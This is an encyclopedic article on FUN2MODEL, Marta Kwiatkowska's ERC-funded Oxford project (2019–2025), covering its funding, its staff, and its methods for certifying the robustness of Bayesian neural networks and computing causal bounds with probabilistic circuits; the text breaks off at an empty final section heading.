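# FUN2MODEL: the Oxford project on model-based probabilistic reasoning for deep learning, 2019 to 2025

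## The 2019 grant: its aim, its plan and its people

The computer scientist Marta Kwiatkowska led FUN2MODEL, a research project on safe and reliable deep learning, at the University of Oxford from October 2019 to September 2025. The name abbreviates "From FUNction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning". The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funding body for basic research, funded the project through an Advanced Grant, a long award to an established scientist. By 2019, Kwiatkowska had spent about twenty years building software that calculates how likely a system is to misbehave. She wanted guarantees of that kind for neural networks, and she also wanted to go beyond networks that turn an input into an output, towards explicit models of causes, agents and beliefs.

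The grant was 2,417,890 euros. According to European Commission data reproduced on the *FUN2MODEL* page of the website Opendata, web and dolomites, 2,301,594 euros was for Oxford and 116,296 for the University of Birmingham, where Kwiatkowska's collaborator Dave Parker then worked. The University of Oxford's *Projects* page mistakenly gives the sum in pounds, as £2.4m. Kwiatkowska was one of 222 scientists who shared 540 million euros in that round, according to the University of Oxford's announcement of the award.

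The grant was signed for five years, from 1 October 2019 to 30 September 2024. By March 2022 the end date had moved. Casadomo (2022), a Spanish news site, reported a six-year project running to September 2025 on the same budget. Kwiatkowska's 2023 University of Oxford job advert, *Research Associate on FUN2MODEL*, offered a contract until 30 September 2025. Neither source gave a reason for the extra year. In *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, on CORDIS, the Commission's database of research results, the team noted that the Covid-19 pandemic struck five months after the project started, but did not connect it with the extension.

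### Functions and models

A self-driving car has to recognise road signs, which it can do with a function that takes in pixels and returns a label such as "stop". An engineer trains a neural network to compute this function by adjusting its numerical weights until it returns the right labels for a set of labelled photographs. The engineer does not have to specify what a road is or why signs stand beside it. The project calls this approach function-based reasoning.

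When a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, the car must decide whether to slow down. To decide, it needs to predict what she will do in either case, which depends on where she wants to go and what she expects the car to do. Model-based reasoning represents her goal and expectations explicitly, so that one can change the car's action in the model and work out what follows.

Recordings of traffic can exaggerate how much a car's slowing leads pedestrians to cross. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the people at the kerb want to cross and half are waiting for a bus. Drivers can often tell which, and they slow for 80% of the people who want to cross and 20% of those waiting for a bus. People who want to cross do so 90% of the time when the car slows and 60% of the time when it does not, while those waiting for a bus step out 10% of the time either way. In the recordings, pedestrians then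 cross in 74% of the encounters where the car slowed and 20% of the others, a gap of 54 percentage points. But if cars slowed for everyone, 50% would cross, and if they slowed for no one, 35% would, so slowing adds only 15 points. The rest of the gap arises because drivers slow mostly for people who already want to cross.

Making the car slow, whatever the driver would have done, is an *intervention*, which means changing part of the process that generates the data rather than observing it. In the usual notation, the recordings give P(cross | slow) = 0.74, but the car needs P(cross | do(slow)) = 0.50. Finding the second probability requires knowing something about why drivers slow, and more recordings of the same kind will not help.

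The case for the project rested on this difference. Kwiatkowska's team wrote in its report on CORDIS that machine learning "typically only learns associations" and "lacks the ability to reason causally" about interventions and "what if" scenarios. The team contrasted "narrow" AI, which does well at perception, with a "strong" AI that would match human intelligence and would have to take account of beliefs, goals and intentions. The report covers the period to March 2024, but the University of Oxford had made the same argument when it announced the grant. The argument is best read as a belief of that time, when image classification was the standard example of what deep learning could do. The traffic example supports a narrower claim, that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from passive recordings. It does not show that neural networks cannot answer "what if" questions, since they may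 also learn from experiments or from text in which people explain causes.

### Adversarial examples and certificates

Even when recognising signs, neural networks were vulnerable to *adversarial examples*. These are inputs deliberately changed in small ways so that a network gets them wrong, often with high confidence. The team illustrated its report with a picture of a traffic sign that a network misclassified dangerously after a minor alteration. The picture came from a 2017 paper by Kwiatkowska's group.

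Testing can find such inputs but can't rule them out, because there are far too many possible alterations to try. A *certificate*, which can rule them out, is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, or a proved bound on the property's probability. For a classifier f and a photograph x, the property might be that f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. The proof covers only those images, so it no longer applies if someone tilts the sign and a pixel changes by more than ε.

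The project looked to Bayesian statistics for a separate problem, the networks' high confidence in their wrong answers. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Bayes' rule combines a prior distribution p(w) with the data D to give the *posterior*, p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w), in which weights that fit the data well receive more of the probability. A prediction then averages over many plausible networks, and the user can treat disagreement among them as a warning. Matthew Wicker's Oxford thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), listed well-calibrated uncertainty among the benefits that Bayesian learning promises in theory. The grant's abstract, which appears in CORDIS's *Robust deep learning that ensures safe and fair autonomous agents*, called for "a fundamental shift towards Bayesian methods".

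### What Kwiatkowska brought to it

Kwiatkowska's own field was *probabilistic model checking*. The user models a system, typically as a set of states with probabilities of moving from one to another, and expresses a property in a formal logic. Software then computes the probability that the property holds. For example, suppose a sender can try up to three times to send a message, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. The message fails to arrive only if all three attempts fail, so the probability that it arrives is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999.

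Models of real systems can be too large to check without a computer. Researchers who checked the Bluetooth protocol built models with more than 10¹⁰ states, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025). Many systems also involve choices that can't be given a probability, such as the order in which several computers act or the next move of an attacker. Researchers usually model these systems as Markov decision processes, and the software looks for the best or worst result over every way of making the choices. Probabilistic model checking can also catch human error. Researchers who applied it to a scheme for building dependable circuits out of unreliable components found a flaw in an earlier analysis of the design.

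Kwiatkowska became known in this field for the program PRISM. Development began at Birmingham in 1998, and her co-developers, Gethin Norman and Dave Parker, had both been her doctoral students. The first public release, in 2001, handled three types of model, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2001) described in *PRISM*. When PRISM won a test-of-time award at ETAPS, a European software conference, it handled twelve types and its bibliography listed more than 850 papers, according to Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker's award talk, *PRISM* (2024).

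FUN2MODEL was Kwiatkowska's second Advanced Grant. The first, VERIWARE, ran from 1 May 2010 to 30 April 2016, according to the University of Oxford's *VERIWARE* page, and brought Oxford 2,060,360 euros, according to CORDIS's *From Software Verification to Everyware Verification*. Its subject was "everyware", the writer Adam Greenfield's word for computers built invisibly into everyday objects. The team's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS describes two results that matter for later work. PRISM-games extended PRISM to several agents whose goals may conflict. HeartVerify let engineers check pacemaker software against a model of a particular patient's heart, and could also find timing delays that saved energy without making the pacemaker less safe.

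The pacemaker work checked software written by engineers against a model of the heart. A neural network that learned its task from photographs comes with no such description. Its behaviour depends on a great many weights that no person chose, so the methods behind PRISM don't carry over directly. According to the abstract, the new techniques would have to "differ from conventional probabilistic verification".

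The group had begun this work before the grant started. Xiaowei Huang, who co-wrote the 2017 paper with the traffic sign, was a researcher there from 2015 to 2017. Min Wu, who began her doctorate in 2015, wrote her thesis on evaluating the robustness of deep networks with provable guarantees. In August 2019, two months before the start date, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues published *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*. Three of its six authors, Luca Laurenti, Andrea Patane and Matthew Wicker, later held research posts on the project.

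### The plan

The team listed four objectives in its report on CORDIS:

1. Develop automatic methods for verifying complex decisions that rest on machine learning, and for synthesising (constructing) ones with guarantees of safety, robustness and fairness.
2. Formulate a framework, based on games, for studying autonomous agents with "cognitive aspects" such as beliefs and goals, and how these agents coordinate.
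3. Develop a compositional framework for calculating how systems of such agents behave, so that an analyst can reason about a large system through its parts.
4. Implement the techniques and evaluate them on case studies of safety, trust, accountability and fairness.

The award announcement had combined the second and third of these. In the report the team also named two obstacles. The first was the conceptual question of how people and robots should interact, given that preferences and goals inevitably influence people's decisions. The second, mainly technical, was the lack of a single framework in which machine learning and logic would both be "first class citizens". The software was to be open source and, where practical, an extension of PRISM.

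The pedestrian example also helps explain some of the tools in the plan and the later work. *Probabilistic programming* means writing a probabilistic model as a program, so that general software can simulate it and infer its unknowns from data. Such a program might draw a goal for the pedestrian at random, then a belief about the car, and compute her next step from the two. Given footage of her steps, the software infers the goals she probably had. A *concurrent stochastic game* models both the car and the pedestrian, who choose at the same moment, and chance then determines the next state. For causal questions, the group later used *probabilistic circuits*, which are networks of sums and products that represent a probability distribution and can answer certain queries about it efficiently.

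The team was small for such a broad programme. The grant paid for three postdoctoral positions and two doctoral studentships, according to the University of Oxford's *Fully Funded Doctoral Studentship in conjunction with the FUN2MODEL project* (2019). The studentship advertised there was on fairness and bias in interactions between agents. Its premise was that existing definitions of algorithmic fairness left out the preferences and emotional states that shape complex decisions. The student was to use probabilistic programming and causal inference to build a Bayesian framework that included them.

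### The team

Nine researchers held posts on the project over its six years, according to the University of Oxford's list of people, *Marta Kwiatkowska*. Laurenti (2019–21), Patane (2020–21) and Wicker (2021–22) worked on guarantees for Bayesian neural networks. Laurenti is now an assistant professor in Delft (TU Delft, *Dr. L. (Luca) Laurenti*) and has won a Dutch grant to verify and control systems using Bayesian neural networks (TU Delft, *NWO ENW-M grant for Luca Laurenti*). Patane is now an assistant professor at Trinity College Dublin. By February 2025, Wicker was a lecturer at Imperial College London and a research associate at the Alan Turing Institute, according to a talk notice from STAI CDT (2025), a British doctoral training centre for safe AI.

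Xiyue Zhang (2022–24) worked on certificates for ordinary neural networks and is now a lecturer, according to the University of Bristol's *Dr Xiyue Zhang*. Gabriel Santos stayed longest, from 2020 to 2025, and worked on concurrent stochastic games and PRISM-games. He and Rui Yan (2021–24) also worked on games whose players perceive the world through neural networks. Pian Yu (2022–24) worked on planning for robots that share tasks with people. Rajarshi Roy (2024–25) studied how to learn formal specifications from data. Radek Piórkowski was also on the project in 2024–25.

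Parker was the external collaborator throughout the early years. The 2023 job advert describes him as coordinating extensions to PRISM's code, and he has since become a professor at Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *David Parker*. Edoardo Bacci, who published with Parker, wrote a thesis at Birmingham on verifying agents that learn by trial and error.

The grant supported doctoral students to different degrees. Benje Wang (2019–23), who worked on causal reasoning, was a student on the project, and the University of Oxford lists Elias Benussi (2020–22), who worked on fairness, as a student "in association with" it. Three others were partly funded by the grant: Rhiannon Falconmore, on the role of explanations and uncertainty in AI safety; Pascale Gourdeau, on how much data a learner needs to withstand attacks; and Emanuele La Malfa, on the robustness of language processing. CORDIS's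 *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning* also includes among the project's outputs Maciej Olejnik's thesis on human decisions and trust and Daqian Shao's on learning decision policies with guarantees, which is dated 2026. The university's list does not link Olejnik's funding to the grant.

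## Guarantees for neural networks, 2020 to 2025

Before the project began, Cardelli and colleagues had estimated the robustness of Bayesian neural networks by drawing networks from the posterior and checking them. They reported the share that passed, with a margin of error and a small chance that the true value lay outside it. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020), the project's first major result on guarantees, removed that chance by showing how to compute a provable lower bound on the probability that a network drawn from the posterior passes.

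### Probabilistic safety

The user chooses a set of inputs T and a set of acceptable outputs S. For a stop sign, T might contain every image within the pixel limit ε of a photograph, and S every output in which "stop" scores highest. Probabilistic safety is the probability that a network drawn at random from the posterior maps every input in T into S:

P_safe(T, S) = Prob( f_w(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ T ), with the weights w drawn from the posterior.

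Once the draw has fixed the weights, the network is an ordinary one, and it either maps all of T into S or it does not. Let H be the set of weights for which it does. The drawn network is safe exactly when w falls in H, so P_safe equals the share of the posterior's probability, or mass, that lies in H:

P_safe(T, S) = ∫_H q(w) dw, where q is the density of the posterior.

Nobody can compute H exactly for a network of useful size. Checking even one setting of the weights is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially long. But part of H is enough for a lower bound, because P_safe is at least the probability mass of any region of weights proved to lie inside H.

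### The method with one weight

Suppose a network has a single weight and computes f(x) = wx. The posterior for w is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the input interval T is [0.9, 1.1], and the interval of acceptable outputs S is [0.8, 1.3]. The outputs run from 0.9w to 1.1w, so the network is safe when w lies between 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.889 and 1.3/1.1 ≈ 1.182. The posterior probability that w lies in this range is about 83%. Testing each input separately would give a higher figure, since even at the worst input, x = 0.9, about 87% of sampled networks give an acceptable output. The difference comes from networks with w above 1.182, whose outputs are acceptable at 0.9 but too large at 1.1.

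In a real network nobody knows these limits, so the algorithm looks for safe weights by trial. It draws a weight from the posterior, say w = 1, and puts a box of a chosen width around it, say [0.9, 1.1]. It then checks every weight in the box against every input in T. The outputs lie between 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, all inside S, so the algorithm keeps the box. The box holds 0.68 of the posterior mass, so P_safe is at least 0.68. If the algorithm also finds the box [1.1, 1.18], where the outputs run from 0.99 to 1.298, the bound rises to 0.81. The boxes must not overlap, or the same mass would count twice.

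Some boxes fail, such as [0.85, 1.05], where the lowest output is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765. The algorithm discards this box even though most of the weights in it are safe. More draws can bring the bound closer to 0.83, but never above it.

With one weight, the check takes two multiplications. For a larger network, *interval bound propagation* computes a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron, one layer at a time. The product of a weight and an incoming value is smallest or largest when each of the two is at its lowest or highest, so there are only four combinations to check. The method adds up the smallest products and the largest products separately, applies the neuron's activation function and moves on to the next layer. If the final intervals lie inside S, every network in the box is safe.

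The intervals always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. Suppose two neurons each copy an input x from [0.9, 1.1] and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The third neuron's output is always 0, but its interval is [−0.2, 0.2] because the intervals don't record that both copies came from the same x. *Linear bound propagation* keeps some of that information by bounding each neuron's output with two linear functions instead of two numbers.

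Wicker and colleagues compared interval and linear propagation on a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft is near. One property required "descend" to remain the top advice throughout certain regions of possible encounters. Interval propagation certified a P_safe of at least 0.974 in 136 seconds, and linear propagation certified at least 0.980 in 723 seconds.

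### Why large networks are hard

When the weights are independent, the probability mass of a box is the product of the masses for each weight. A box that extends one standard deviation either side of the mean holds 68% of the mass for one weight, but only about 2% (0.68¹⁰) for ten. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) point out in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that with 1,000 weights, even a box of three standard deviations holds less than 8%.

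Wider boxes would solve this if they could pass the check. At six standard deviations, a box for a million weights still holds 99.8% of the posterior mass. But it also contains networks with far more extreme weights, so it is likely to pass only when the posterior is so narrow that six standard deviations is a tiny change in each weight.

This matters for the boldest claim in the 2020 paper, that the method could certify networks with millions of weights. The evidence came from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Batten and colleagues found that the posteriors of these networks had standard deviations of about 0.00001, which makes the sampled networks nearly identical. They also found an error in the code that computed P_safe, corrected it, and reran the 2020 method. For networks with two hidden layers, the average certified probability was 72% with 256 neurons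 per layer, 22% with 512, and zero with 1,024. The last, with about 1.9 million weights, was the only network in the rerun with more than a million. The perturbation was also small, with no pixel allowed to change by more than 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The error was in the code and does not affect the theorem. Batten and colleagues also improved the search by growing each box until it fails the check, instead of fixing its width in advance. One version grows the box further in directions that make the output safer. In the one-weight example, it could move the right edge of [0.9, 1.1] as far as 1.18 while hardly moving the left edge. For a network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, this raised the average certified probability from 26% to 58%, but for the largest network the probability stayed at zero.

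### From sampled networks to the final decision

The user of a Bayesian network normally sees only the averaged answer. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) called the robustness of that answer *decision robustness* and renamed the earlier quantity *probabilistic robustness*. The two can differ a good deal. In the one-weight example, the average of wx is x, because w has mean 1. On T this average ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, so the decision is robust even though 17% of the sampled networks are unsafe.

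A classifier averages the probabilities that the sampled networks give to each class. To bound this average, the method again draws boxes of weights. For each box, it finds a lower limit on the probability that any network in the box gives to the right class for any input in T, and multiplies this limit by the box's mass. It then adds up the results, assuming a probability of zero for weights outside the boxes. A total above 0.5 proves that no input in T can change the decision.

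The 2023 paper also added upper bounds on P_safe by collecting boxes of weights that are certainly unsafe. In the example, every w from 1.2 to 1.4 gives at least 1.32 on the input 1.1, and every w from 0.6 to 0.88 gives at most 0.792 on the input 0.9. These boxes hold about 0.14 of the probability mass, so P_safe lies between 0.81 and 0.86.

The main experiment tested 40 small networks that advise an aircraft to turn left or right to avoid another. The networks had about 5,000 parameters, and computing a bound took 0.544 seconds on average, so the team could divide the whole space of encounters into 1.8 million boxes and check every one. It certified 74% of them as safe, meaning that P_safe was above 0.98, and 21% as unsafe, meaning that P_safe was below 0.05. The rest were undecided. The networks were 92% accurate, so the team concluded that roughly 18% of the decisions were correct but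 not robust, counting the undecided boxes as failures. The advice to turn sharply was the least robust, perhaps because the training data contained fewer examples of it.

The largest network had 471,000 parameters and classified images of two German traffic signs, a 50 km/h limit and a warning of construction ahead. The perturbation allowed each colour value to change by at most 2 steps out of 255. Of 250 test images, the team certified 53.8% as correctly classified under every such change. The team used a form of adversarial training that favours weights with good worst-case behaviour, using bound propagation. This reduced accuracy from 98% to only 72% on a task with two classes, but without robust training the team could not certify any of the images. The team concluded that the network was not good enough to deploy.

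The same bounds can certify that a network's confidence is low, which is useful when the input belongs to none of the classes the network was trained on. The team proved that the traffic-sign network's confidence would stay below 55% on 398 of 400 images of random noise, and on eight of ten nonsense signs, whatever small change an attacker made.

These percentages don't match the boxes the team reported using. For the aircraft networks, it reported five boxes that reached 2.5 standard deviations either side of the sampled weights. By the paper's formula, one such box can hold at most 0.988 of the mass for each weight, and 0.988 multiplied by itself 5,000 times is practically zero, so five boxes cannot add up to 98%. The traffic-sign experiment, with three boxes of three standard deviations and far more weights, has the same problem. Unless the team used wider boxes than it stated, the reported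 probabilities are too high, and the results are more useful for illustrating the method's purpose than for judging what it can achieve.

The group also adapted the bounds to control, where each prediction becomes part of the input to the next and errors can build up. In 2021 it bounded such sequences of decisions, and in 2024 it bounded the probability of reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*.

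### Are Bayesian networks robust by nature?

Bayesian neural networks appealed to researchers partly because they were thought to resist attack without special training. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone, Laurenti, Patane, Wicker and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical argument for this idea. Real images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A network that fits the data perfectly can still change sharply in directions that lead off the surface, and attackers exploit those directions. But for every such network, there is another that fits equally well and slopes the opposite way. Averaging over the posterior cancels these slopes, so an attacker who relies on them has no direction to follow.

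The proof applies to infinitely wide networks with unlimited data, and it assumes that the surface is flat. The evidence for finite networks came from experiments, but *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) found errors in their code that had weakened the attacks. The code averaged the slopes of the individual networks instead of taking the slope of the averaged prediction's error. It also converted scores into probabilities twice, and numerical overflow turned many slopes into zeros. The original experiments had reported that networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most faithful method of approximating a posterior, kept 97% accuracy under a standard attack on MNIST. With the errors fixed, accuracy fell to about 2%.

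Feng and colleagues then trained their own Bayesian networks by four methods and attacked them on three image datasets. They found no significant advantage over ordinary networks. The attacks also produced images that the networks misclassified with more confidence than they had in clean ones, so the networks' uncertainty did not serve as a warning. This weakens the grant's case for a shift to Bayesian methods, because that case relied on uncertainty to expose mistakes. Feng and colleagues did not dispute the theorem about the infinite limit.

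This criticism doesn't invalidate the certificates, because they don't depend on Bayesian networks being robust. A correct certificate covers every attack within its set of inputs, including attacks nobody has invented. If the network is fragile, the algorithm finds few safe boxes and returns a low number. A certificate can also be correct even if an attack with a larger perturbation succeeds. Feng and colleagues let each MNIST pixel change by 0.3, which is 300 times the limit in the 2020 experiments on two-layer networks.

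The certificates are limited in another way, because P_safe refers to an approximation of the posterior. Nobody can compute the true posterior of a realistic network, so the 2020 method fits a normal distribution to it. Suppose the true standard deviation in the one-weight example were 0.2 instead of 0.1. The true posterior would then give the safe weights a probability of only 0.53, but the certified value for the approximation would still be 0.81. The guarantee holds for someone who deploys the approximate network, but it doesn't show that a safe network is 81% probable given the data.

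In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) studied a simplified case where they could characterise the distribution of predictions exactly. They found settings where different weights fitted the training data well but led to separate peaks in that distribution. An approximation with a single peak can miss the others, so it may differ greatly from the exact distribution.

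### Better bounds after 2020

Laurenti and Patanè continued this line of work after leaving Oxford. With colleagues in Delft and Colorado, they addressed the problem of scale by avoiding boxes of weights. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) bounds the average prediction and therefore decision robustness. Once the values entering a neuron are fixed, the weighted sum of a thousand independent normal weights is also normally distributed, with a mean and variance that are easy to calculate, so the method does not need to enclose each weight separately.

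The method starts at the last layer and works backwards. It expresses the average output as a function of the values in the last hidden layer, and bounds that function above and below with simpler piecewise linear functions. It then averages these bounds over the random weights of the layer before, and repeats the process until it reaches the input. The final bounds cover the whole approximate posterior, including its tails.

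Adams and colleagues compared their method with a 2021 method that ignores weights far from the mean. On a standard problem about robot-arm movement, using a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, their upper and lower bounds on the prediction were 0.04 apart. The older method's bounds were 45 apart, too wide to be useful, when it kept weights within five standard deviations of the mean. The largest improvements were four orders of magnitude. On convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, the older method certified somewhat larger perturbations, but only by leaving out much of the posterior.

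Zhang and colleagues, working at Oxford with partial funding from the grant, returned to sampling, this time to measure how badly a network does in its worst cases, which an average can hide. Their score runs from −1 for a confident correct answer to 1 for a confident mistake. On images of clothing with random noise, one network averaged −0.19, but the worst quarter of its outputs averaged 0.89. On MNIST, the method took about 4 seconds, compared with 25 for BNN-DP, and gave tighter bounds. The comparison overstates its advantage, though, because its bounds hold only with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, and it samples the perturbations, while BNN-DP covers the worst one.

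### Learning robustly and finding the safe inputs

All of these methods check a network after training. In 2019 Pascale Gourdeau, with Varun Kanade, Kwiatkowska and James Worrell, studied when a learner can be expected to produce a robust classifier, and proved that the answer depends heavily on the data. Without assumptions about how the data are distributed, no learner can guarantee robustness for any non-trivial class of rules from a reasonable number of examples, even against an attacker who can flip only one bit of the input. More computing power would not help, because the examples provide too little information. Robust learning becomes possible for some simple rules when the data are spread out evenly enough and the attacker can change only a few bits.

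PREMAP, a tool developed by Xiyue Zhang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, approximates the *preimage*, the set of inputs that lead to an acceptable output. In the one-weight example with w fixed at 1.2, an ordinary check would show only that the network is not safe on all of T, because 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. The preimage also shows that every input up to 1.083 is safe, which is 92% of T. For a real network, PREMAP divides the inputs into pieces and uses linear bounds to build regions that lie inside the preimage or enclose it. A successor in 2025 extended the approach to convolutional networks and to attacks that cover part of an image, such as a sticker on a traffic sign.

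### How far the proofs reach

Size remained the main obstacle for Bayesian networks. Wicker and colleagues noted in 2023 that the computation their method requires grows with the square of the number of neurons, and that its bounds loosen as networks grow. BNN-DP did better, but the largest average perturbation it certified on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, was 0.00011. The standard attack that Feng and colleagues used on the same collection allows about 0.031, nearly 300 times as much if both figures use the usual pixel scale. Ordinary networks are easier to verify because their weights are fixed, so a proof has to cover only the inputs. Even for these networks, Feng and colleagues observed that certified guarantees apply only to perturbations much smaller than those used in attacks to test robustness.

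## Models of causes and of human decisions, 2020 to 2026

The certificates for neural networks cover small changes to an input, such as a few altered pixels. A decision rule can also fail because the world that produced its data has changed. Suppose an insurer gives a discount to drivers who have taken a driving class, because its records show they have fewer accidents. If reckless drivers then take the class to get the discount, the records no longer describe the insurer's customers. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska, 2021) treated such changes as interventions and calculated how much harm they could do.

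### How wrong a decision rule can become

A *causal Bayesian network* is a diagram without loops in which arrows run from each cause to its direct effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. An intervention replaces some tables and leaves the others unchanged, and it may also add or remove arrows. After the insurer introduces its discount, the table that links attitude to risk with driving classes changes, but the table for accidents need not.

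Wang and colleagues add the decision rule to the diagram as another variable, so that a wrong decision becomes an event with a probability. The *interventional robustness problem* is to find the highest probability of a bad event e under any intervention the user considers plausible:

IntRob = max P_N′(e), over every network N′ that a plausible intervention can produce.

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, a test is positive for 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, and a clinic treats everyone who tests positive. The clinic misses some ill patients (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01) and treats some healthy ones (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), so its error rate is 0.19. Suppose other clinics then adopt the rule in places where the disease rate d ranges from 0.05 to 0.3 and the false positive rate f from 0.1 to 0.4. The error rate is 0.1d + f(1 − d). It is highest, at 0.385, when f is 0.4 and d is 0.05, because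 when the disease is rarer there are more healthy people to treat by mistake. It is lowest, at 0.10, when f is 0.1, whatever the disease rate, because the test is then wrong for 10% of both the ill and the healthy.

A person can find the worst case by hand when there are two unknowns, but in one of the team's tests, interventions on six variables of a car-insurance network allowed about 10³⁶ possibilities.

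### Bounds from a circuit

The team avoids this search by compiling the diagram and the decision rule into a circuit of sums and products. For the clinic, the circuit adds one branch for the ill and one for the healthy, 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2. In a larger circuit, branches share repeated calculations, so it can be much smaller than a list of every case.

The algorithm computes an upper bound by replacing the sum over each variable open to intervention with a maximum. If the disease rate could take any value, the clinic's sum would become max(0.1, 0.2) = 0.2, the error rate in a population where nobody is ill. It needs only one pass through the circuit, which must branch on causes before their effects. The bound can be too high because the same table entry may appear in several places, and the algorithm may use a different value for it in each.

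A second algorithm finds a lower bound. It starts from one intervention and changes one row of a table at a time to make the error more likely, until no single change raises its probability further. The final intervention produces the stated error rate, though another may produce a higher one.

Wang and colleagues tested the bounds on three standard networks: the insurance network, win95pts (for diagnosing printer faults) and hepar2 (for diagnosing liver disease). They bounded the probability of a false negative in eight tests. The two bounds were equal in four tests and never more than 0.016 apart. The widest gap was in the test with 10³⁶ interventions, where the worst-case probability lay between 0.328 and 0.343. The largest circuit, with more than 120 million connections, took over a minute to compile, but each run took at most a few seconds.

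For the insurance network, the team also trained a simple classifier to predict whether a claim's medical costs would exceed a thousand, using the driver's age, driving history and type of car. It wrongly predicted low costs for 2.5% of customers. If drivers could misrepresent their history, the bound on this error rate rose to 7.2%, the share of all customers who had high costs, because the classifier predicted low costs for anyone whose history was "None", whatever their age or car. If drivers could instead change the cushioning inside the car, the bound was 6.1%. The classifier had no information about cushioning, so this change increased errors by making expensive injuries more common.

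These guarantees depend on the accuracy of the diagram. If it omits an important cause, the bounds may not hold when that cause changes. The classifiers were also small, with 3 to 16 input features, so the results provide little evidence about networks that process photographs. *Causal Inference Using Tractable Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) described a way to compile a causal diagram into a circuit before its probabilities are known and then estimate them from data. The circuits sometimes stay small even for diagrams that researchers had considered too densely connected.

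### When the probabilities are uncertain

The 2021 method treats each table as either exactly known or completely free, so it can't use the clinic's ranges. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) extended the method to *credal networks*, in which a probability may lie anywhere within a stated set, such as an interval. At each sum, the algorithm uses the worst weights the set allows. For the clinic, these are a disease rate of 0.05 and a false positive rate of 0.4, which give 0.385.

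Wijk and colleagues also give an example where the bound is too high. A disease has a severe strain, which accounts for at most 10% of cases. Patients with this strain test positive half the time and show symptoms with a probability v between 0.4 and 0.8. Doctors treat patients when the test and the symptoms agree, so they wrongly refuse treatment when the two disagree. For the severe strain, the probability of disagreement is 0.5v + 0.5(1 − v) = 0.5, whatever v is. So at most 5% of all patients have the severe strain and go untreated.

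The circuit gives 7% instead. It branches on the test result first, then uses v = 0.8 after a negative test and v = 0.4 after a positive one, although v must have a single value. If it branched on symptoms first, v would appear only once and the bound would be exactly 5%. So the team also tried up to 30 branching orders for each query and kept the best bound.

On 768 queries that an exact method could solve, the upper bound was too high by an average of 0.0018 with one order and 0.0015 with the search. With one order, the method took about 8 milliseconds per query, including compilation, compared with 626 for the exact method. It also produced bounds for hepar2, which has 70 variables, while the other methods ran out of memory. But the upper and lower bounds for hepar2 were about 0.09 apart on average, so the true worst case was much less certain.

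### Causal questions for a learned circuit

Both methods start from a network whose probabilities are given, at least as ranges. In *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023), Wang and Kwiatkowska instead learned a circuit from data and used a causal diagram to decide what to calculate from it.

The pedestrian example already used the most common calculation, *backdoor adjustment*. It averaged the crossing rates of the two groups at the kerb, weighted by their size: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. In general,

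P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) P(y | x, z),

where z stands for variables that account for the common causes of x and y. If z contains 202 yes-or-no variables, the sum has 2²⁰² terms.

A suitable circuit can compute a huge sum in one pass, but this formula also requires division by P(x, z). Because 1/(a + b) is not 1/a + 1/b, a circuit can divide by a sum one branch at a time only if at most one branch is non-zero for any given input. Wang and Kwiatkowska proved that backdoor adjustment is #P-hard for the existing classes of circuit, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. They then designed circuits whose branches cover different values of x and z, so that at most one branch is non-zero after the algorithm sums over y, and the calculation takes polynomial time.

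The new circuits also make *front-door adjustment* tractable. This technique infers a cause's effect from a measured variable that transmits it. For a more complicated diagram called the extended napkin, the team's method works for one chosen intervention at a time but cannot produce a single circuit that covers all of them. The method does not work for mutual information, a measure of how strongly two sets of variables depend on each other, unless the circuit gives some combinations of values zero probability in advance. Apart from the #P-hardness proof, these limits do not rule out a better method.

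An exact calculation can still give a wrong answer if the circuit has learned the wrong distribution. The team trained circuits on 1,000 examples from each of five networks and compared them with simple counting. On the largest network, with 202 adjustment variables, the average error was 0.038 for the circuit and 0.098 for counting. On the smallest, with four, the error was 0.27 for the circuit and 0.014 for counting. The circuit is therefore most useful when there are too many combinations to count. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (2024) extended the approach, which builds complex queries from simple operations, to other kinds of circuit, including logical ones.

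### Learning from confounded decisions

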